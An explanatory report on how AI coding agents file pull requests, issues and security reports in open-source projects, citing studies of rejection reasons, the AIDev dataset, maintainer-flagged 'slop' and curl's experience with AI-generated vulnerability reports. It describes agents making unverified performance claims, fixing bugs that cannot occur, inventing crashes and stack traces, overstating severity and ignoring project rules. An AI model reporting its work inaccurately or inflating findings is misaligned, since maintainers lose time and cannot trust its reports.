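# AI agents in large software projects: how automated pull requests and generated documentation fail, and how to test for it

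## How agents come to file issues, pull requests and documentation

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language, reads a software project's files, runs commands and edits the files until it has a result to submit. Most of the work that outsiders can see happens on GitHub, a website where people store and share software. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and a record of past changes. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature can open an issue, which is a report or request in the project's public tracker. Someone who has already written a fix can open a pull request (PR), which is a proposed change to the files. Maintainers are the people who can accept or reject it. In open-source projects, as Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh explain in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), contributors usually make the change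 in their own copy of the repository and submit it from there, so maintainers can accept work from people they have never met. Changes to documentation are submitted the same way, since manuals and installation guides are also files in the repository.

Agents start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, according to the company's figures, reported in *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026). The share stood at 17% in March 2026 and passed 40% in September, when the count reached 110 million, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some teams use several agents together. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes the "software factory" that the company Vercel runs for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. One agent reproduces a reported bug, another writes a fix and another reviews the fix. Four weeks after starting the factory, Vercel said it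 produced 25 to 35% of the pull requests the company merges. Agents at Astro, a web framework, sort incoming issues and get the person who reported a bug to try the proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it.

Contributions have become easy to produce but still take a lot of work to check. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, people and tools had to work through thousands of raw AI findings to produce 99 checked bug reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Automated review has not solved this problem so far. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) found that after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025, human pull requests got through review faster, but bot pull requests took longer and the total burden on maintainers grew.

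### One pull request from request to merge

Cal.com is an open-source scheduling program where people publish the hours when they are free and others book them. Its getSlots function, which works out which times to offer, took around six seconds when it had hundreds of date ranges to handle. Devin, an agent made by Cognition, wrote a fix, which became pull request 21371. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,262 performance fixes by agents, describes the pull request piece by piece.

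Devin opened the PR from its own GitHub account at 01:51. It divided the PR description, the title and text that explain a change to reviewers, into the problem, the solution and the testing. It reported that the running time had dropped from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, an 85-fold speedup. A footer linked to the record of Devin's run and listed a cal.com address for the person who had requested the work.

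The diff, below the description, shows the exact lines that a pull request adds and removes. Devin added 37 lines and removed 24 in the file that computes the slots. The old code went through every slot boundary for each slot it considered, so doubling the slots roughly quadrupled the work. Devin's version sorts the boundaries by time, searches backwards from the latest and stops at the first match. The base is the code before a pull request, and the head is the code with the change applied. If a claimed speed-up is correct, the head should finish the same job faster than the base by the stated factor.

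Devin also added a 49-line test that creates up to 2,000 date ranges, runs getSlots on them and fails if the calculation takes two seconds or more. The test runs in continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that a project runs on each proposed change, so anyone who later brings back the slow loop will see the test fail. Qi and colleagues point out that the test would miss a smaller slowdown. If 70 milliseconds is the right figure, getSlots could become more than twenty times slower and still pass.

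The change then went to review, where people read it, comment on it and either approve it or ask for corrections. Three minutes after the PR opened, a maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second. At 03:00 a second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it into the project's code. The whole process took 1.1 hours.

Nobody in the thread reported running the measurement again. The maintainers may have done so privately, and the number may well be right, but the only public evidence for the 85-fold gain is Devin's own account. When Qi and colleagues re-executed other agents' performance fixes, many fell short of their claims. GitHub's timestamps show that the PR stayed open for 1.1 hours, but they don't show its review time, meaning the time people spent reading, checking and answering it. Studies nearly always have data on how long PRs stayed open but not on their review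 time.

Other agents start from an issue. A maintainer assigns the issue to GitHub Copilot, which writes a patch and opens a PR with a detailed description. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a case in which a reviewer then asked for a change, and Copilot made it in a follow-up commit (a saved set of edits) and replied in the thread. Not every agent could do this at the time. When an agent doesn't respond, the reviewer has to make the correction themselves or give up on the PR.

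### Who asked for the change

Cal.com's maintainers were reading work that their own team had requested. Many agentic PRs (pull requests whose changes an AI coding agent wrote) go to maintainers whose team did not request them. People discussing "AI contributions" often fail to distinguish the two cases.

The reader of a PR is often the agent's operator, the person or team that runs the agent and answers for its output. A developer runs OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code in their own project, the agent opens the PR through the developer's account, and the developer merges it. Among the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues collected, operators had merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Of 306 such self-merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those carried no human text. An inflated or padded description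 does the operator little harm, because they typed the request, know what it was for and can skip the prose. It becomes a problem later if a colleague has to work out from it why the code changed.

When a team invites a bot account, as cal.com did, the person who reviews its pull requests may not be the one who requested the work. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules work through their own accounts, so another account has to merge their pull requests. The reviewer can still ask a colleague what the change is for, and has usually seen the agent's earlier work. In a YouTube video quoted by MacManus, Vercel engineer Lars Grammel says that a team which has watched one agent with one prompt succeed at a certain kind of bug will "develop trust in that particular agent configuration". Merge rates are consistent with this. Repositories with no earlier work from an agent accepted 37% of its performance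 fixes, while those that had already merged twenty or more of its pull requests accepted 70%. Qi and colleagues caution that the number of earlier merges reflects how busy the repository is as well as the agent's past success.

When an outsider sends unrequested agent output, the maintainer has none of this. If a stranger had submitted cal.com's description word for word, the team would have had to find out whether anyone waits six seconds, whether the new code returns the same slots as the old, and whether the sender had run it or could answer a question about it. Neat headings and a benchmark figure used to suggest that somebody had spent time on the problem. Agents include them by default, so the maintainer can no longer learn much about the sender from them.

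Maintainers call low-value generated contributions "AI slop", a subjective label with no agreed measure. Flue, a framework for building agents by Astro's creator Fred Schott, now automatically closes every outside PR and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside PRs. MacManus reports that these projects use agents heavily themselves, so their maintainers' objection can hardly be to machine-written code as such. But a stranger's PR comes from an agent setup the maintainers don't know and an operator they can't hold to account.

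In the data of Qi and colleagues, projects accepted 77% of performance fixes from an owner's account and 6% (three of 48) from accounts with no recorded association to the project. This gap is a poor measure of how much outsiders are disadvantaged, because nearly all the unassociated accounts were Copilot's or Devin's, and GitHub lists a bot account as unassociated until the repository merges its first PR. The 6% therefore mostly describes bots that had not yet had a PR merged, whether or not someone on the team had invited them.

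Two PRs in crewAI, a toolkit for running groups of agents, make it easier to separate the effect of who sent a PR from the effect of what it changed. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated results in a prompt. Two minutes later, a comment labelled as written by a crew of AI agents appeared from a collaborator's account. Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the PR within seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it. One pair is weak evidence, and Qi and colleagues say that only interviews could show what an approver weighs. Across the project, though, people other than the author also approved agentic PRs less often, 31 of 283 compared with 205 of 284 human ones.

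### The AIDev dataset

Most field studies of pull requests by AI agents draw on one collection, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan built at Queen's University in Canada. The Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) used AIDev's 2026 release for that year's mining challenge, and many papers followed.

AIDev identifies agents' PRs by the traces the agents leave. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who followed its method, list the main ones: a branch name that begins with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", a PR from Devin's account, or a line in the PR's text crediting Claude as co-author. AIDev stores each PR's title, description, agent, outcome and dates. For repositories with more than 100 stars (users' public bookmarks, which roughly indicate popularity), it also stores the comments, review verdicts, diffs, linked issues and a timeline of events. A language model labelled each PR in this subset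 by type of task.

The same three researchers introduced the collection in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), and it has grown quickly since.

| Release | All agentic PRs | PRs in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 (500 stars or more) |
| MSR 2026 | 932,791 | 33,596 (over 100 stars) |
| Version 4 | 2.7 million | 71,677 (over 100 stars) |

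Most papers use the subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 PRs for new features, 8,106 for bug fixes and 3,887 for documentation in this subset. Findings about "agentic PRs" in general are therefore mostly about code.

They also pool the situations that the previous pages separated. AIDev does not record who merged a PR or the author's relationship to the project, and Qi and colleagues had to fetch both from GitHub separately. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged PRs in the subset were merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Only 39.7% of all the PRs drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. An average merge time for the whole subset therefore mixes operators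 merging their own PRs with maintainers reading someone else's work.

The data's age is the more serious limit. The PRs in the MSR release date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and version 4 stops at 24 October 2025. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that every repository in the MSR release is an early adopter, since agents were working in it before August 2025. The ranking of agents has since changed. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 PRs and Claude Code wrote 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). On 31 October 2026, the tracker *Agent Trends* (2026) found Claude's mark on 19.8% of all public pull requests, far ahead of Codex, Devin or Copilot.

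AIDev missed much agent work even in the period it covers, because developers can commit an agent's work directly to a repository without opening a PR. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents in commits and configuration files. They found that counting only PRs misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters who show up in commits, while counting only commits misses practically all Codex users. Neither method detects agents that leave no trace.

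Newer collections exist, such as the one in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers pull requests from Java projects up to April 2026. But recent work still uses AIDev. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) took its sample from there and limits its conclusions to fairly popular open-source projects. A failure rate from AIDev describes the agents of 2025, and today's may well do better. Its evidence on how maintainers respond probably goes out of date more slowly, although a project that received one agentic PR a month in early 2025 may treat them differently now that they come every day.

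## Deciding whether a pull request should be opened at all

A pull request can be a mistake even when its code is correct. The project may already have the fix, or may not want the feature, and a maintainer still has to read the PR, work out what it is for and close it. Tests don't catch this problem because they only check how the code behaves.

Duplicates are the simplest case. An agent picks an open issue and submits a fix while another contributor's PR for it is waiting for review, or after someone has merged a fix and forgotten to close the issue. Sometimes the maintainers have assigned the issue to someone else, who is halfway through the work. Sometimes they are still discussing what to do, and the PR implements an approach they haven't agreed on.

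Other PRs don't start from an issue. An agent with a vague instruction to improve a project may add a feature that nobody has discussed, or repair a fault that cannot occur. The second mistake tends to come from reading code without running it. For example, a function might crash on an empty list, but all the code that calls it checks for that first. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, a guide for contributors to its library of AI models, warns that agents often pursue such "theoretical bugs", which rarely if ever cause problems in practice.

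A PR can also fail before review starts because of its size. An agent can correct one typo in a comment in seconds, but a person still has to look at the change. A PR that rewrites thousands of lines may be more than anyone is willing to read.

### How many rejections come from duplicates and unwanted changes

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected PRs by five agents from the AIDev dataset and assigned each a main reason for rejection. They classed 228 (38%) as abandoned, meaning the PR closed without meaningful human engagement and any activity on it came from bots. Another 142 (23%) duplicated work in another PR, and 99 (17%) failed the project's automated builds or tests. Maintainers rejected 24 as unwanted, and one reviewer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Wrong or incomplete code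 was the main reason for only 34 rejections.

These percentages are out of all 600 PRs, including 38 that were gone from GitHub before the researchers could read them. Of the other 562, 142 (25%) were duplicates, more than all the code failures combined (133).

Ehsani and colleagues' definition of a duplicate requires only that the work exist in another PR and that a maintainer refer to it. Both PRs can come from the same person, so a duplicate isn't necessarily a case of an agent sending a project a fix it already had. In the one example the paper quotes, from the data library pygraphistry, a maintainer closed a PR because a newer one combined a group of related changes. That looks like a team tidying up its own work. An operator who sets three agents on one bug and merges the best result would also leave two PRs that fit the definition.

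Agents have the opportunity to duplicate each other's work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of the agentic PRs in AIDev's popular repositories were open at the same time as another agentic PR in the same repository. But PRs that are open together can be unrelated, so this figure doesn't show how many of the 142 were an operator's parallel attempts. Finding out would require comparing who requested each PR in a pair, which Ehsani and colleagues do not report. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents burden outside projects with repeated work. It may also be too low as a measure of repeated work in general because, as *Before the Pull Request* (2026) points out, a duplicate that an agent abandons early never becomes a PR.

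Human contributors' PRs also get rejected because the project has chosen another solution or the change has become obsolete. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 109 rejected PRs from each of five agents and 109 from people. The project had chosen another solution in 15.6% of the human cases and 9.2% of the agentic ones. Obsolete changes made up 5.5% of human rejections and 0.7% of agentic ones. The human figures rest on only 17 and six PRs, so the exact gaps mean little, but they don't support the idea that duplication is unique to agents.

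Nakashima and colleagues list excessive size among seven rejection reasons found only in agentic PRs. It was the reason for 8 of the 545 agentic rejections, seven of them from Claude Code, and none of the 109 human rejections. If size also accounted for 1.5% of human rejections, a sample of 109 would still contain no such cases about one time in five. The finding may well be right, since earlier work also found that agentic PRs were larger, but this sample is too small to establish it.

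### Pull requests that maintainers label as slop

AIDev identifies PRs by the traces agents leave, and many of those PRs come from the project's own team. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) instead looks at PRs that maintainers had marked as slop in 10,000 of the most popular and mature repositories on GitHub. Maintainers mark a PR by renaming it or attaching a label, so the researchers searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam", and labels for similar terms. The search, which ran to the end of July 2026, returned 1,959 PRs. One researcher checked them and removed 173 false matches, such as PRs in projects where "slop" means something else, which left 1,786.

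All 1,786 PRs were in 76 repositories. Transformers had 454 and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291, which together made up about 42% of the total. Half of the repositories had four or fewer. The PRs were opened by 1,074 accounts, most of which opened only one, although one account opened 52.

The earliest flagged PR dates from July 2024, and no month before September 2025 had more than five. There were 13 that September, 50 in October, and 36 in November and December combined. The count then rose to 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May, when 14 repositories had their first flagged PR. June had 327 and July 335, so the rise had levelled off, at least for the moment, when the data ended.

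Projects closed 97.9% of the flagged PRs without merging them, half of these within about six and a half hours. They merged 11, and 27 were still open. The median flagged PR had one commit and touched two files. The medians were the same in a sample of 166,884 PRs from before AI coding tools, and projects merged about 85% of those. A filter on size would therefore miss most of the PRs that maintainers object to. A rule that every PR must link to an issue would also miss most of them, since two thirds of the flagged PRs linked to one.

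Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed upfront that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Nobody confirmed that AI had written the remaining PRs, so the other authors may not have been hiding anything. Only 4.1% of the authors objected to the label or the closure, though.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each PR. The table lists the reasons they recorded at least ten times, roughly ordered from those anyone could verify to those that rest on the maintainer's impression. A PR can have several reasons.

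| Reason | What the maintainer objected to | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build failure | The code does not build | 42 | 40 |
| Insufficient verification | No adequate evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | The underlying problem remains | 64 | 56 |
| Issue already fixed | The project had solved it | 18 | 7 |
| Duplicate | Another open PR has the same change | 76 | 48 |
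| Superseded | A new PR took over all or part of the change | 12 | 8 |
| Issue hijacking | The issue belonged to someone else | 15 | 4 |
| Speculative change | A fault that never occurs, or an undiscussed feature | 46 | 35 |
| Pointless change | No visible benefit | 92 | 73 |
| Inappropriate size | Too large or too small | 37 | 33 |
| Low quality | Poor code or tests | 36 | 32 |
| Inconsistent changes | Parts of the PR contradict each other | 49 | 42 |
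| Preposterous changes | The change makes no sense | 122 | 99 |
| AI policy violation | The project's rules on AI | 141 | 90 |
| Guideline violation | Other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Repository misuse | Advertising, or trying out a tool | 13 | 12 |
| Unresponsive author | No answer after submission | 20 | 16 |
| Author's profile | The account looked suspicious | 82 | 68 |
| "Looks AI to me" | No other reason given | 117 | 79 |
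| Unspecified | Nothing | 439 | 100 |

Submitters could have avoided many of these PRs without being better programmers. Maintainers cited the AI policy or other contribution rules 229 times, and a failed build or an incorrect fix 106 times. Some of the broken rules concern small matters, such as filling in a template, but others would have ruled out the PR entirely. For example, maintainers closed one PR to Click under a policy against any use of generative AI.

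The entry "looks AI to me" is harder to act on. It covers PRs that maintainers described only as appearing machine-written, and bots gave the same reason in another 54 cases. Someone who wrote their own code could be given this reason and have no specific criticism to respond to.

Raskin and colleagues' table shows that 439 flagged PRs received no explanation, about a quarter of the 1,779 that were still available when they read them, although they say that most received none. Of those 439, 339 came from Transformers and Click. In the other 74 projects, maintainers left roughly one flagged PR in ten unexplained. Closing PRs without explanation seems to happen mainly in the two projects with the most to close, which fits the researchers' suggestion that maintainers tire of explaining.

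The total of 1,786 is a lower bound. The search misses any worthless PR that a maintainer closed without using one of the search terms, and Raskin and colleagues could not estimate how many there were. People also delete these PRs; seven disappeared between the search and the reading, and others may have gone earlier. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) adds that a project that turns off pull requests no longer appears in any sample of new ones, so data for later months may leave out some of the projects with the worst problem.

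The researchers counted maintainers' judgments, so the data can include a beginner's clumsy handwritten PR that a maintainer called slop and miss a useless agentic PR that nobody did. The term also became popular during the same two years, so part of the rise may come from more maintainers using it. For this reason, the researchers treat the trend as a correlation. They also warn that popular projects probably attract more slop PRs and are more likely to label them as such, so 76 in 10,000 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all GitHub projects affected.

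### What a rejection without a reason can show

Counting every rejected pull request as a programming error will make agents look worse than they are, because many rejections have little to do with the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 717 closed agentic PRs, including 353 that were rejected. They found an observable technical failure in 126 of the rejections (35.7%), such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had a workflow cause, such as the PR being a duplicate, going inactive, or having been opened only as a test. They could find no reason for the other 117 (33.1%).

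Between 35.7% and 68.8% of the rejected PRs had a technical fault, depending on how many of the 117 unexplained PRs had one, so rejections may overstate agents' errors less than Peralta and colleagues conclude. The workflow group also contains avoidable mistakes. For example, an agent that submits a duplicate wastes a maintainer's time even though its code works, and a search might have prevented it. The share of rejected PRs in which the agent or its operator did something wrong is therefore probably higher than 35.7%, which counts only those that were visibly broken.

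In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects merged 83.8% of 567 agentic PRs and 91.0% of 567 human ones. Technical problems with the approach or the code accounted for only 4.4% of the agentic rejections. That figure may understate such problems, because *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.7% of the rejections in the 2025 study came without feedback. Rabbi and colleagues also examined 219 rejected security PRs and found no feedback on 38.8%.

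The share of rejections counted as unexplained depends heavily on how hard researchers look for a reason. Two groups studied the bug fixes in AIDev that projects had closed without merging. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found no rationale for 4.0% of them and found that another PR had resolved the issue in 22.1%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found no clear reason for 49.3% and attributed only 5.9% to another PR.

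Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, but the gap remains when Codex is excluded from both samples. Both groups were then sampling from the same 1,497 rejected fixes. In the non-Codex part of Alam and colleagues' sample, 5.5% of PRs had no rationale, or about 10% counting those that nobody reviewed, and 27% had lost out to another PR. The two samples may differ in their mix of agents, but hardly enough to explain the difference between 10% and 49%. Alam and colleagues also checked whether another merged PR had closed the linked issues, which probably let them find a reason for many PRs that were closed without explanation.

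| Study | Rejected PRs | No reason visible | Duplicate or overtaken by other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% (no human engagement) | 23% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | not given separately |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | 62.4% | 15.6% |
| Alam and colleagues, fixes | 326 | 4.0% | 22.1% |
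| Abujadallah and colleagues, fixes | 306 | 49.3% | 5.9% |
| Rabbi and colleagues, security | 219 | 38.8% | 5.0% |

A rejection without comment shows that the project did not take the change in that form. GitHub usually also shows who closed the PR and when, which can help narrow down the reason. Nakashima and colleagues found contributors who closed their own PRs the day they opened them, without any discussion, and such closures are not evidence of what the maintainers thought. Other contributors had only been trying out an agent. When a maintainer closes a PR without comment, they may be fatigued, have a policy of not replying to suspected slop, or have discussed it in a private channel.

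Closing a pull request without comment does not show that the code was bad, or even that anyone read it. The crewAI deletion described earlier lapsed when Devin proposed it but was accepted when a developer did. Silence does not show prejudice against agents either, since the human PRs in Nakashima and colleagues' sample met with it almost as often. Most agentic PRs, including merged ones, draw no comment from anyone but their author. Merge rate is therefore a weak measure of an agent, because it counts each silent closure as a failure.

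### What to check before opening a pull request

An operator or agent can look for most of these problems in the project's public record, ideally before the agent writes any code. They should first look for existing work. vLLM, which makes software for running language models, gives agents three commands for finding it. One displays the issue with its comments, another lists open PRs whose text mentions the issue number, and the third searches open PRs for a few keywords from the affected area. If an open PR already makes the same fix, vLLM doesn't allow the agent to open another. If the agent's approach is materially different, vLLM asks it to explain the difference in the issue.

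Both of vLLM's PR searches cover only open PRs, so they can miss a fix that the project has already merged. Running the same searches on closed PRs would find that fix, as well as earlier attempts that the maintainers rejected, sometimes with an explanation that also applies to the new PR.

Operators who run several agents need to check their own queue too. *Before the Pull Request* describes an experiment with grite, a tool that lets agents coordinate their work on one codebase. Letting an agent reserve a task did not stop others from redoing the same work unless the agents also shared a record of what they had done. Assigning each issue to one agent is therefore not enough if the others can't see what it has finished.

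The next step is to confirm that the issue describes a real problem by reproducing the bug on the current version of the code. Hugging Face says that reported bugs very often come from something on the user's own machine or have a different cause than the user thought. Agents tend to believe the report and fix a problem that isn't there. An agent that can't reproduce the bug should question the person who reported it instead of opening a PR.

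An issue can be real but not available to work on. The issue page shows whether the maintainers have assigned it to someone, and the comments show whether they have agreed on a solution. If an open issue has no assignee and no reply from a maintainer, that doesn't mean the maintainers want a pull request for it. The *Contributor Guidelines* of p5.js, a JavaScript library used in art and teaching, recommend that newcomers ask to be assigned one issue at a time to reduce overlapping work. For major architectural changes of more than 500 lines, vLLM expects contributors to discuss and justify the design in an issue first. Hugging Face tells contributors to coordinate on the issue and wait for approval.

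Contribution rules should be read in full, because a single passage can mislead. In the documentation section of its guide, Hugging Face says that typo fixes are always welcome, but in the section on agents it tells contributors to avoid PRs that fix a single typo. A notice at the top overrides both sections for many readers. In it, Hugging Face asks first-time contributors not to use agents for issues or PRs at all, and autonomous agents not to open either for now. An agent that reads only the section relevant to its task would miss these restrictions. Rules may also be in a separate context file, such as AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents instructions about a project, and some projects limit how many PRs an outsider may have open. In an earlier version of the guide, from June 2026, Hugging Face warned that its rules would probably change rapidly, so they need to be checked again before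 each contribution.

Sometimes an agent should not open a pull request at all. The *AGENTS.md* file in llama.cpp, another project for running language models, instructs agents to tell their users that the project does not accept AI-generated pull requests, and to direct them to existing issues to talk with other people. Hugging Face argues more generally that someone who only forwards an agent's output adds nothing, since the reviewers could have run the agent themselves. To be worth a maintainer's time, the contributor has to add something, such as tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it.

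An agent told only to open a pull request will rarely stop for these reasons. Its instructions also need to let it report back that an existing pull request already fixes the bug, that it could not reproduce the bug, or that the project's rules forbid the submission. Posting the same material as a comment on the issue does not avoid the problem, since Hugging Face complains in its notice about agent-written comments as well as pull requests.

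## Checking machine-written issues and bug reports before filing them

An agent that decides against a pull request can still file an issue, and a bad issue can waste more of a maintainer's time than a bad pull request. A pull request comes with a diff, so maintainers can see what it changes and run the tests on it. An issue contains only claims about existing code. A maintainer has to reproduce the problem to confirm it, and one failed attempt doesn't prove the report wrong, because the reporter may have used different settings.

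A commenter on GNOME Blogs' *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026) prefers generated pull requests to generated issues because even a poor pull request contains code that someone might salvage, while a false issue can take hours of a volunteer's time and produce nothing useful.

### How generated reports mislead

Some reports describe crashes that never happened. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who sort security reports about the Chrome browser, lists several signs of this. A report may refer to functions that don't exist, claim a crash without a stack trace (the list of functions a program was running when it failed), or include a trace that the code could never produce. A quick search of the code exposes many of these inventions. Chromium tells its staff not to analyse an AI report in detail unless it has a plausible trace or a simple demonstration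 that looks workable.

Other reports quote real code but give it a made-up consequence, the same mistake as in the speculative fixes described earlier. These reports take longer to reject because every cited line exists, so the maintainer has to check everything that calls that code. Chromium warns that models produce convincing sequences of steps leading to a failure that cannot occur in practice.

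A report can also start from a real problem. A user sees an error, asks a model to explain it and files the explanation. In *Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026), Armin Ronacher, who works on the coding agent Pi, calls this the most frustrating failure at the moment. The report contains the user's observation, but mixed with guessed causes, suggested fixes and references to the wrong code. Maintainers can't safely ignore such a report. In *I want your own words*, the developer who blogs as seanmonstar (2026) describes being torn between not wanting to read one and knowing that something may be broken.

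The wrong diagnosis misleads the maintainers' agents too. When Ronacher gives an issue to Pi, it treats the diagnosis as evidence and follows it. The team's standard prompt tells Pi not to trust that analysis and to work from the code, but this only partly helps, because the report has already turned one narrow observation into a long list of hypotheses. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that agents were less likely to fix bugs with longer reports, though this may be because harder bugs need longer reports.

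*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, examined 120,918 bug reports that people filed in 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models labelled the reports, and reviewers settled the disagreements. AI involvement rose from 0.7% of reports in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and the true share is probably higher, since many reporters don't mention using AI. Reports with AI involvement were more complete than others but not necessarily more likely to describe a real bug. The odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce it and 1.42 times as high when AI had helped to diagnose it. AI help with writing the report made no clear difference.

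Liu and colleagues count a report as valid if maintainers confirm the bug, even if the report explains it wrongly. The result for diagnosis therefore doesn't contradict Ronacher.

### What happened at curl

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it and still leads its development, has published figures on its security reports for years. These reports claim to have found a vulnerability, meaning a bug that an attacker could exploit.

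In 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, but Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, was already wondering whether to stop. The project received about two reports a week, but eight AI slop reports had arrived in the previous week. Around 20% of reports were slop, and only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

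On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent curl the first accurate security report that appeared to come from AI. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI analysis tool. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes as a result. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of Aisle brought the total to more than 400 possible problems, few of which were completely false. By May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

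Bad reports also kept coming. In the last full week of December 2025, curl received nine reports and confirmed one. Stenberg mentioned a 736-line report that could have been 20 lines in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (27 December 2025). At the end of January 2026, curl announced that it was ending rewards, and they stopped on 1 February. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for receiving them, to GitHub. Two weeks later, Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026) that the volume was down but slop had already appeared in the new inbox. The move to GitHub turned out to be a mistake, and curl went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

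The reports then improved sharply. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the curl project was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

Ending the rewards may have put off people who only wanted money, but it doesn't explain why more reports arrived afterwards. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. He told etn.se, in *New problem*, that better tools were the main reason.

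Better reports gave the curl team more work. In early 2025, the team received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, so it rejected just under two a week. By late May 2026, it was receiving more than one a day. At seven a week with 15% confirmed, it would accept one and reject six, several of which would still contain a bug to fix. For each confirmed vulnerability, someone has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on this work.

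The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the maintainers' relief at having time for waiting pull requests, neglected code and holidays. The pause did not reduce the flow of reports for long. On 26 October, curl began asking people to file less serious vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, partly so that more people could help assess them.

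On 5 November, OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs to check open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner had found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases but had overstated the severity of most of them. The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with April's figure, because curl had since raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

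Stenberg may withdraw curl from the scanning service if its findings stay minor, since they mostly concern problems that no user has run into. But in September the same scanner found one of curl's most serious flaws in years, and the maintainers moved a release up by two weeks to fix it. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* in October 2026 that invented reports have almost disappeared and that every recent report involves AI. The main problems now are the number of reports, their length and their exaggerated severity, and the key maintainers are close to the limit of what they can handle.

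### Reports that arrive with an analysis and a fix

In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil Alexander (2026) says that issues sent to his project now often include an AI-generated analysis, and that security reports often include a proposed fix as well. He suspects that many of the senders want a credit for their GitHub profile and may not use the software. His team has become more selective in rating the severity of reports, and sometimes declines to publish a notice for a minor vulnerability.

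An analysis and a fix save time only if they are right. The maintainer has to check whether the explanation is correct and whether the fix removes the cause, in addition to checking whether the problem exists. Stenberg still encourages reporters to send patches, even imperfect ones. A maintainer can test a patch by applying it and repeating the steps that caused the problem, but can't test a written explanation of the root cause this way.

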